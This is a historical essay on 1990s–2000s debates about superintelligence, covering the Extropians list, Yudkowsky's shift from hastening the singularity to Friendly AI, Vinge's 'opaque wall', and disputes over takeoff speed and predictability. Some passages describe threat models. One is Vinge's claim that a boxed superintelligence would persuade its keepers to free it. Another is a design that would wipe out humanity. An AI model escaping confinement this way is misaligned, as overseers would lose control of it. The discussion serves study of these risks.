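# Speculation about superintelligence in long-term technology planning: fiction, engineering or forecast

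## The question and the communities that argued over it

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual tasks. From the 1990s on, a loose circle of people, many of them outside universities, tried to work out what such a system would do, when it might arrive and how to prepare for it. With no example to study, they relied on arguments, invented stories, calculations from physical law, mathematical models and curves of past growth, and they disagreed sharply over whether any of this counted as knowledge. Some regarded scenarios about such machines as science fiction. Others thought they could analyse the machines in advance, as an engineer analyses a bridge before it is built. Many of the programmers who wanted to write the software replied that nobody would learn anything reliable until early systems were running. The dispute moved beyond this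 circle when funders, AI companies and governments began to plan around the same scenarios.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. It is also the name of a research community formed in the 2000s to build such AI. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have coined the word in 1957, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), a survey by Bostrom, a philosopher who helped organise the movement.

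The singularity is, roughly, a supposed turning point at which superhuman intelligence changes history, but authors differ on what it includes. The earliest use that Bostrom cites comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines. Later writers, including the novelist Vernor Vinge, usually meant more specifically that AI able to improve itself would bring radical change within a very short time. Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought this likely, while others expected no sudden change from AI.

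### Lists and institutes

Much of the early argument took place by email. Max More and Tom Morrow started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first met transhumanist ideas on the institute's mailing list, the Extropians list. The group's politics were at first libertarian. Bostrom wrote that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best of them were well ahead of anything in print. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who later helped to start the AGI conferences, wrote a wary portrait of the group, *The Extropian Creed*. He counted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among its well-known names, and said the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997. In June 1999 a member mentioned that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody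 had archived its early days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of a great library.

Yudkowsky was one of the list's most insistent voices on superintelligence. He placed himself at one end of its range of opinion and the economist Robin Hanson, whom another member called a singularity sceptic, at the other. He added that an average outsider would think the two of them were arguing over minor details. Even the list's sceptics had already accepted much that most people outside it would not.

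Other forums followed. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly to make the movement more academically respectable. The thread *Singularity mailing list* describes two offshoots that members of the Extropians list could join by September of that year, one on the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it, the other on practical ways to survive the singularity. The SL4 list (for "Shock Level Four") carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an outside chronology. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, helped to run an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, and became the Machine Intelligence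 Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its researchers studied the subject there until it closed in 2024. The AGI researchers published a collective volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2007 and held a yearly conference from 2008. The communities overlapped. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for the AGI volume, and Hanson was a research associate of the Oxford institute when MIRI published his long dispute with Yudkowsky as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

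### Four questions and one machine

People on these lists asked four questions, often in the same message: whether such a machine could exist, whether anyone would build it, when that would happen, and what people should do about it now. People easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another, as the scenario at the centre of most of the disputes shows.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

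Even if every step holds, the argument starts from a machine that already outdoes all human designers. It doesn't explain how to build that machine or establish how far the process would run. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment: how much additional intelligence a machine gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. In a toy calculation, the first redesign adds an amount *g* of ability, and each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to at most *g*/(1 − *r*). That limit is twice the first gain at *r* = 0.5 and a hundred times the first gain at *r* = 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit as long as the redesigns continue. Even an exact value of *r* would not give a date, because a round of redesign might take an afternoon or ten years.

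In April 1999, Lyle Burkhead asked the Extropians list whether the singularity was inevitable. Yudkowsky answered that it was "absolutely contingent", since runaway nanotechnology could destroy the planet first. But he also held that if anyone survived, the singularity would come eventually, because he saw no other stable outcome. Jason Spencer accepted that it was highly likely, objected that inevitability was a far stronger claim, and wondered whether Burkhead suspected the list had grown numb from its own ideas. They disagreed about what would happen, and nobody in the exchange needed to doubt that superhuman intelligence was possible.

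People could be certain that the singularity was coming and still disagree about whether to do anything about it. Burkhead mainly questioned why anyone should spend time and money on it if it was going to happen anyway. Dan Clemmensen (1999) replied that the singularity was inevitable but its timing was not, and that sooner was better because people who died beforehand would not benefit and a war, a plague or a comet might come first. Clemmensen doubted that anyone could influence its course, but added that if both a good and a bad singularity were possible, and people could affect which they got, doing so would be humanity's last and most important job.

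Dates settle the matter no better. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to pass beyond human level, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He put humanity's chance of coming through at 30% at most, and concluded that it could not afford to be choosy about what kind of singularity it got. The member who quoted these figures back, den Otter (1999), did not dispute the dates. Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky overrated the danger from nanotechnology and underrated the danger from superhuman minds, and proposed to leave for space, perhaps for Mars, and to delay the singularity at almost any cost until one could become superhuman oneself. The two wanted different things and feared different things, and no timetable could have reconciled them. (The nanotechnological war did not come by 2015, and Yudkowsky's case for haste had leaned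 heavily on it.)

A date can also be a target rather than a prediction. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. He wanted a self-improving AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He described this as his guess at the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date. Scoring 2010 as a failed forecast would be a mistake, though it would be fair to ask what evidence supported the deadline.

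Bostrom distinguished more sharply than most between whether a technology is possible and when it might arrive. He wrote that even if Drexler's molecular machines are physically possible, it is very difficult to settle in advance how hard they are to develop and how long that will take. Exploratory engineering, the practice of calculating from well-tested physical law what could be built, addresses only possibility. Bostrom also argued that revolutionary technologies, including superintelligence, deserve serious attention even from someone who thinks their early arrival improbable, because the effects would be so extreme. That seems right, but it does not establish whether to build faster, build more carefully or not build at all.

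### The charter of April 1999

On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a new mailing list to the Extropians and posted its charter. He called its members Singularitarians. Their common interest, he wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), was to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible" by creating various "ultratechnologies". The list was to open on 11 April. (The charter itself has "Sunday, March 11th", a slip, since that day was a Thursday; later chronologies have copied it.)

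He was fond of the parent list and wrote that, at its height, it consisted of extremely intelligent people throwing off sparks of future shock. But he had repeatedly heard three complaints about it: its members spent too little time on practical matters and what to do now, none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and there were too many poor posts.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to give planning and speculation separate lists. The new list was for specific efforts and immediate choices. He excluded futurist debate, discussion of the singularity proper, the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, and techniques of personal improvement. He also excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, except that a member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. Finally, he excluded any other question that did not reflect an immediate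 choice in achieving a reachable goal. He called such questions entirely legitimate and directed them to the Extropians.

The posting rules, which a second archived copy preserves in more detail, follow the same idea. Most posts were to be announcements. Members could discuss technology in connection with a business, but there was no subject heading for technology alone. Someone with a view on general strategy could post an article. Others could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. A member who wanted to continue could move to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality. A member needed at least 80% support in a vote to say that "Singularitarians" as a body thought something. Members could, however, argue in the ordinary way about anything too sensitive for public discussion, and Yudkowsky described his list of topics as a suggestion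 for those who had proved themselves.

Recruitment was openly about resources. The first priority was an environment that would attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". The movement had more brains than money, so Yudkowsky expected to relax the standard of dedication enough to admit any interested millionaire. Just before the launch, he had told the Extropians that being a Singularitarian was, for the present, about money. After some questions, he clarified that the list was not only for the rich, that the merely curious could not join, and that he was considering posting a weekly summary for the Extropians. The charter groups science-fiction authors with webmasters as popularisers who would learn from researchers how to present accurate information to the public, and gives them no part in working out what would happen.

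This was a sensible way to get things done, and the complaints behind it were probably fair. Earlier that year Anders Sandberg, another regular, had asked for better analyses of the future, free of both monsters and wishful thinking, but the charter made no provision for them. It also had a weakness that better moderation would not have fixed. The list's purpose, to reach the singularity quickly, assumed that this future was desirable, and whether it was desirable was the first question it excluded. A member who began to doubt the assumption could object briefly to a particular project or go elsewhere.

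Yudkowsky made the same assumption in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He defined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to bring the singularity about, and remarked that what people believe about it should make little difference to what they do. Someone who expects an economic boom that ends poverty should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects every human mind to move into a private paradise. This holds as long as every outcome being considered is good. He did allow for Singularitarians who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity, provided they expected to die too.

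### From hastening the singularity to preventing a bad one

Yudkowsky had held this aim since at least November 1996, when he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Although the essay was meant to argue that minds smarter than human are utterly incomprehensible and that discussing life after the singularity is futile, it also offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

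Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the two positions with an argument from 1997, which he later reconstructed, with evident discomfort, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He had argued that either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, all outcomes are worth zero, and that case drops out of any calculation of what to do, so people should act as though life has a meaning. They have failed to discover it in 2,500 years of philosophy, and therefore need a superintelligence to find it. If someone objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity, then either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong and the objection has no force. He came to see that he had assumed, without stating or defending it, that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be moved by the considerations that people mean by the word "right".

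Yudkowsky's first, small doubt came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalled wondering whether some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He therefore began to think about how to give a machine a fallback morality, which he called Friendly AI. By 2001 he had published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design study on whether creating such a mind will benefit the world. He later described the work as still a contingency plan at that point. He dropped an earlier idea for an open-source crash programme but, according to his *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, still meant to start coding as soon as there was enough money.

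Yudkowsky dates his full break with his earlier thinking to late 2002. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and was also trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to occur without any thought. From these three cases he drew the general notion of an optimisation process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities, whether or not that range is good. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) concludes that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He found it embarrassing that the idea had come out of a story. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", which he thought would damage a person's standing among AGI researchers more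 than almost anything else they could say.

Yudkowsky was recalling events from at least six years earlier, and he warns that he is unsure of their order and even of the years. One reader who had known him at the time placed most of the change about a year earlier than he did. Documents from the time support the first half of his account. *The Singularitarian Principles*, as revised in April 2001, says that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". The evidence for the collapse of 2002 is mainly his own word. MIRI's own history gives the institute's founding goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a tax-form purpose, in use from 2000 to 2006, of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" one. Both descriptions fit the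 intermediate stage of Yudkowsky's thinking, a year or two in which he wanted to accelerate progress and also wanted friendliness as insurance.

A change in his opinion of what the machine would do was enough to make him reverse the plan. He does not report, in any of these accounts, a new doubt that superintelligence was possible or a new date for it. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone has worked out how to align such systems with human values.

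## Conceptual argument: can anything be known about a world with superintelligence?

Yudkowsky first wanted to hasten the singularity and later to prevent a bad one. Each plan depended on a belief about what a superintelligence would do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave reasons to doubt that anyone could justify such a belief. If the strictest reading of his argument is correct, nobody can choose between two plans by comparing the worlds they would lead to, and long-term planning for superintelligence has no basis.

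### The opaque wall

Vinge, a novelist who also worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought the new intelligence might come from AI, from large computer networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology.

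Vinge's argument for a break in history is an analogy. Natural selection tests each adaptation in the world itself, which is slow. People can run through possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

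He offered less support for the claim that people cannot see past this point. He reported that "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place godlike beings millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. This is evidence that some capable people found it difficult to extrapolate that far, but it does not show that doing so is impossible. A novelist also needs far more detail about a future world than a planner does.

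Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster, while a "strongly superhuman" one differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought the best guesses about the later world would come from considering the strong kind. He guessed, for instance, that minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged.

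Vinge did make predictions about superintelligent machines, most confidently when he rejected Drexler's suggestion that people could confine them and use their results safely. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free, though he did not say what the advice would be.

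Vinge also argued that competition between countries and companies makes the singularity unavoidable if it is possible, but that people can still set its initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push might not be clear. A reader who took the opaque wall literally would have to say that no push is better than any other.

### Three claims under one word

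In September 1997, Bostrom argued against defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Clemmensen had told the Extropians that he used the word this way, as Vinge did. Bostrom replied that on this definition the singularity would not occur for anyone who made a single meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon". Bostrom had his own reason to care about this, because his paper *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy that would aim to make predictions.

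The following year Hanson tried to have the idea examined properly, because conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) announced that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings and that thirteen had responded. Vinge would reply, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians list. I. J. Good, Minsky and Drexler were among those invited who sent no comment. Most of the thirteen already took superhuman machines seriously, so the debate tested the idea among people inclined to like it. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

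In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims: *verticality*, that technological progress will become extremely fast; *superintelligence*, that minds far beyond the human level will exist; and *unpredictability*, that people before the event cannot know what the world will be like after it. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they all belonged to the definition of a singularity. He asked whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two claims came true and the third failed. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

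Bostrom then argued that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know about the world after the singularity, not just that they know little about it now. Anyone who believed this would have no motive to steer towards a good singularity, because they could not tell how present actions would affect the world afterwards. He also thought that including unpredictability in the definition of the singularity created a mental block.

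Sandberg sorted the meanings of "singularity" differently. It could be a *transcension*, in which people change into something completely different and unknowable, an *inflexion point*, where the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off, or a *prediction horizon*, a date after which things become too strange to predict or understand. An inflexion point is a fairly ordinary claim about a curve, and a prediction horizon depends on the observer. Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous meaning. Many discussions ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, which he compared to believers closing an argument with "It is the Will of God". He also thought the idea made people feel helpless, as though the event were destiny.

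Commentators repeatedly compared the singularity to religion. David Brin, a novelist and physicist, put it in a long line of hopes for human transcendence. Earlier versions relied on prayer or mental discipline, and later ones on Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He observed that such hopes often came with some contempt for contemporary society and appealed to bright people whom that society treated unkindly. Another novelist, Damien Broderick, regretted that the expected dates for the singularity fell so close to those of the millennial prophets. Vinge accepted the point and suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

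Brin's survey of past enthusiasms is a good reason to check the arguments more carefully than usual, but it cannot show which of them fail. He believed that a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", given how quickly weapons of mass destruction were spreading. His survey should have made him wary of that inference.

### Goldfish, butterflies and general minds

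Vinge said that posthumans would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson objected that minds do not fall on a single scale where each is unable to understand anything well above it. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language, and the theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and narrow ones. A general mind could be slow and ignorant and still grasp the nature of a much better mind if someone explained it in enough detail. The commentator Damien Sullivan likewise thought that minds with more speed and memory would differ from human ones only as one computer differs from another. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he considered the existence of such a gap above the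 human level purely a matter of belief.

This is a reasonable reply to the goldfish analogy, but it shows only that people could follow an explanation if they had one. Planners have to work before a superintelligence exists, when nobody can give them that explanation.

Hal Finney answered the analogy on its own terms, using insects as his example. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, but they have a crude model of the world that works reasonably well on people. A butterfly that avoids large animals also avoids humans, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive around humans without any idea of what people are thinking. Humans might likewise predict simple things about posthumans, at the level of detail humans can handle.

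Finney's point refutes the claim that nothing can be predicted, but it offers only limited reassurance. Insects inherited those habits from ancestors that had lived among large animals for millions of years, and the habits fail against something new, such as a windscreen or an insecticide. People have no comparable experience of superintelligence.

The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but anyone following the campaign could give the result a high probability. People can also rule things out, as physicists did in 1982 when they showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, so further thought might reveal other limits on future machines before anyone builds them. Nielsen was less sure that people could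 say much about social, political and economic institutions, the subjects most planners want to know about.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of progress, and it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but served by extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". That was a little generous, because Vinge had also written that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he now had only that intuition to support it.

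### Why speed matters to what people can know

In a slow transition to superintelligence, people could watch, learn and correct their mistakes, so they would not need to predict everything beforehand. Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, disputed two parts of the argument that the transition would be fast.

More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, because cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, have not yet made anyone much smarter. A machine that only thought faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world in days or weeks. It would need money, the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and time to build physical things. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent. He expected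 "a Surge, not a Singularity", with improvements in intelligence that might take years, decades or even centuries.

Hanson added the economic argument that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so becoming smarter can get harder even as the improver gets better at it. He noted that average IQ scores had climbed for a century without accelerating. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to a century ago, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. In the century since, computers had become vastly faster but growth had hardly changed.

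Finney answered that computers might matter only past some threshold, since their total power was still tiny compared with that of human brains. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth. But he said that if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

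Hanson thought the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*. In that argument, computers as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running at twice the speed, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time speed has become infinite. Hanson replied that the number of humans had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky then said he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation.

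More and Hanson showed that Vinge's analogy with evolution does not establish how fast the transition to superintelligence would be. They did not show that it must be slow, because people still did the designing in all their examples. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question ten years later. Vinge still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. If it was slow, he said, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

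### Vinge's scenarios and Hanson's concession

On 16 September 1998, Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge set out the possibilities as he saw them "for planning purposes". Either the singularity does not happen, or happens without anyone being able to recognise it; or there is a hard takeoff; or there is a soft one. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, very fast if hard and gradual if soft.)

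Vinge also ranked specific outcomes, while calling it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from networks of many small processors. His second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Two gentler routes tied for third: the amplification of human intelligence by computers, and "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of people and their machines merging into a kind of global organism. Vinge gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the list, but ranking outcomes at all is odd for someone who thinks the future is opaque. The two outcomes he considered most likely would also call for opposite preparations.

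Vinge also suggested how to tell which scenario was coming true. In his reply to the commentators, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why no singularity had ever been possible. They might cite a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. A machine a million times as powerful as some baseline would then gain only twice as much as one a thousand times as powerful. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he would bet on it if programmers went on building large systems by deterministic engineering. If they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology, and the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later were best described in animal terms, he would expect the singularity. Developers of the leading AI systems in 2026 train large neural networks instead of writing out their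 behaviour line by line, and these systems often give different answers to the same question. By Vinge's test, this is evidence for the singularity, though it came later than he guessed and doesn't show what would happen afterwards.

The ranking did not satisfy Hanson, who replied, "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept and an analysis specific enough to hold people's attention, but he now thought Vinge simply meant by "singularity" that big changes will come when superhumans do. Vinge had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast things would then change, but in Hanson's view he would not elaborate on or defend them.

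Yudkowsky had resisted the exercise from the start. Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept so that the topic would not mean something different to everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the question was about Earth's singularity, which Vinge had only noticed. But he accepted that a debate would need a specific model with assumptions people could challenge, which was much what Hanson wanted. On 20 September Mitchell Porter announced to the list that he had discovered what will actually happen at the singularity by writing down the possibilities and flipping a coin.

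Later writers often made the singularity easier to analyze by leaving unpredictability out of the definition. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. *Against the singularity hypothesis* adopts a definition with three parts: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), treated Vinge's event horizon as one of three separate schools of thought whose strong claims tend to contradict one another. Vinge himself continued to work with scenarios, and Vinge (2005) still rated the singularity the most likely non-disastrous future.

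### What Bostrom's argument proves

Bostrom argued that if the future were completely unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to steer it. The argument is valid, but it gives no evidence that people can predict anything about the future. Someone could accept the argument and conclude that steering is pointless.

Planners can use this argument to decide which case to prepare for. Let *p* be the probability that some useful prediction is possible, *b* the expected benefit of steering if it is, and *c* the value of the resources steering would use. Steering is worthwhile if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. If *b* is a thousand times *c*, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. Since the stakes may be enormous, a planner can reasonably act as if prediction is possible while thinking it unlikely. But estimating *p* and *b* requires evidence from outside the argument.

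Yudkowsky's 1997 argument about the meaning of life had the same form, and he relied on an unexamined assumption about the remaining case. A planner who sets aside unpredictability runs the same risk. Knowing that some push would help is no use without knowing which one, and a push in the wrong direction makes *b* negative.

Some planning would also remain possible if the later world were unpredictable. People who know nothing about that world can still compare it with the present one, and may prefer to keep the present for longer. Den Otter wanted roughly that in 1999. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes the related point about urgency that people who cannot say what superintelligent beings will intend can still reasonably expect profound changes. That expectation may be a reason to hurry, but it is not a basis for choosing what to do.

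Bostrom gave separate arguments that prediction is possible at all. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics should explain part of their behaviour. Most importantly, they would have great power to make the world fit their values, and people could influence those values because people would build them. The future would then follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each ending in the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the winning values favour.

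The argument from values is the most useful of these for a planner, but also the most open to objection. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. Four years later, Yudkowsky decided that he had been about to make such a mistake, though he wanted nothing like park benches. Bostrom also conceded that someone who knew which values would prevail might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

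### Predicting moves and predicting results

Distinguishing what a superintelligence would do from what would result eases much of the disagreement. A weak chess player cannot reliably predict every move of a much stronger one, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and be just as strong. But as the gap in skill widens, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to predict. Under the standard rating system, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 0.5 between equals, about 0.91 with a gap of 400 points and about 0.99 with a gap of 800.

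Vinge's argument about the locked house works in the same way. He could not say what the fast-thinking prisoner would advise, but he was nearly sure that it would get out. His premise that superhumans would be far beyond human understanding justifies concluding that people could not foresee their methods, but not that people could foresee nothing about the outcome.

The chess forecast, however, rests on knowledge that nobody in 1998 had about superintelligence. The spectator knows that the player is trying to win. If someone had secretly set a chess program to lose, greater skill would make a loss more likely. The ratings come from a long record of finished games, and the rules fix what either side can do. There is no such record for a machine that does not exist, and people only partly know the limits on its actions. They can therefore make only a conditional forecast that a sufficiently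 capable machine with a certain goal will probably achieve it. Even in chess, the forecast covers only who wins, not which pieces will still be on the board at the end. Similarly, a forecast that a machine will achieve its goal does not tell people what will happen to them.

A conditional forecast can still guide a plan. It gives planners a reason not to rely on precautions that work only if someone has listed the machine's possible moves in advance, and a reason to find out what goals the machine will have before it becomes that capable. Formal models of agents were later attempts to describe those goals in general terms.

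## Stories as evidence: the charge of fiction and the counter-charge

A forecast of what a superintelligence will achieve depends on beliefs about its goals, and many people took those beliefs from films. When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people's first response more than half the time was to mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He objected in a 2003 talk, and at length in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), that these people were relying on fictional evidence by treating an invented story as an observation of the world. Within months, a critic replied that futurists like Yudkowsky were themselves writing bad science fiction.

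### Films that nobody believes

Yudkowsky agreed that nobody takes the *Terminator* films for prophecy, but he found that people still reasoned from them as they would from a historical case. In the films a nuclear war begins on 29 August 1997, and people who had seen them did not spend that day in fallout shelters. Yet when he said "suppose we build a very smart AI", they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone of someone asking about a real war on another planet.

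A real historical case would deserve some weight as evidence, but an invented one does not, partly because authors choose events for their drama. Bostrom had pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out with no warning and no successor, though this may be far more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots. Yudkowsky thought that allowing for this bias would not be enough, because a storyteller has to describe a single course of events. As a parody of a story that keeps several possibilities open, he described a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A forecaster can list probabilities like these, or write "I don't know".

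Yudkowsky also argued that nearly all the evidence for a very specific proposition is needed just to make it worth considering, and that someone who starts from a film has gathered none of it. If the odds against a proposition begin at 2^100 to 1 and each bit of evidence halves them, 98 bits leave odds of 4 to 1 against, a probability of 20%. Nine more bits bring the odds to 128 to 1 in favour. Starting with whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, also leads people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and to forget to ask how many kinds of mind an engineer could build.

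Yudkowsky also caught himself using fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that Vinge did not expect links between brains and computers to make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using a fictional character's injuries to defend a view of the future. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç as crippled, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge thought most likely. Vinge's opinion is worth having, but his essays are a better source for it than his novels, because a story is weak evidence of what its author thinks.

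Yudkowsky's claim that films distort later thinking is weaker than his point about logic. He reasoned from laboratory work on priming, in which glimpsing a word affects people's later judgements, that a two-hour film must do much more damage. Psychologists have since failed to repeat many of the more striking priming results, and he cited no study of how films affect anyone's forecasts. His point about framing, that a journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* has left out every other future, doesn't depend on those experiments.

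### The charge turned round

Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric who blogged about the politics of technology, spent much of 2007 arguing with the blogger Michael Anissimov and other Singularitarians, whose way of talking he called "superlative". In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), he explained that they treated technology as a force that acts on its own, and gave it the sublime significance that people more often look for in religion. He did not apply the word to the expectation of big changes, which few people would dispute. A month later, in *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he matched their ideas to the traditional attributes of God: superintelligence to omniscience, greatly extended powers (above all, very long life) to omnipotence, and superabundance to perfect benevolence. Theologians had never reconciled these attributes with one another, and Carrico thought the technological versions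 drew their emotional force from the same incoherent wish.

He had agreed with Anissimov that a new technology can rather suddenly give some people great power over others, and that this is an important subject. But he did not think that debating whether some distant, idealised machine was possible in principle helped anyone discuss it better. He compared the Singularitarians who calculated "the Robot God odds" to monks debating how many angels can stand on a pinhead. Such a debate can reward ingenuity and feel technical to the people in it.

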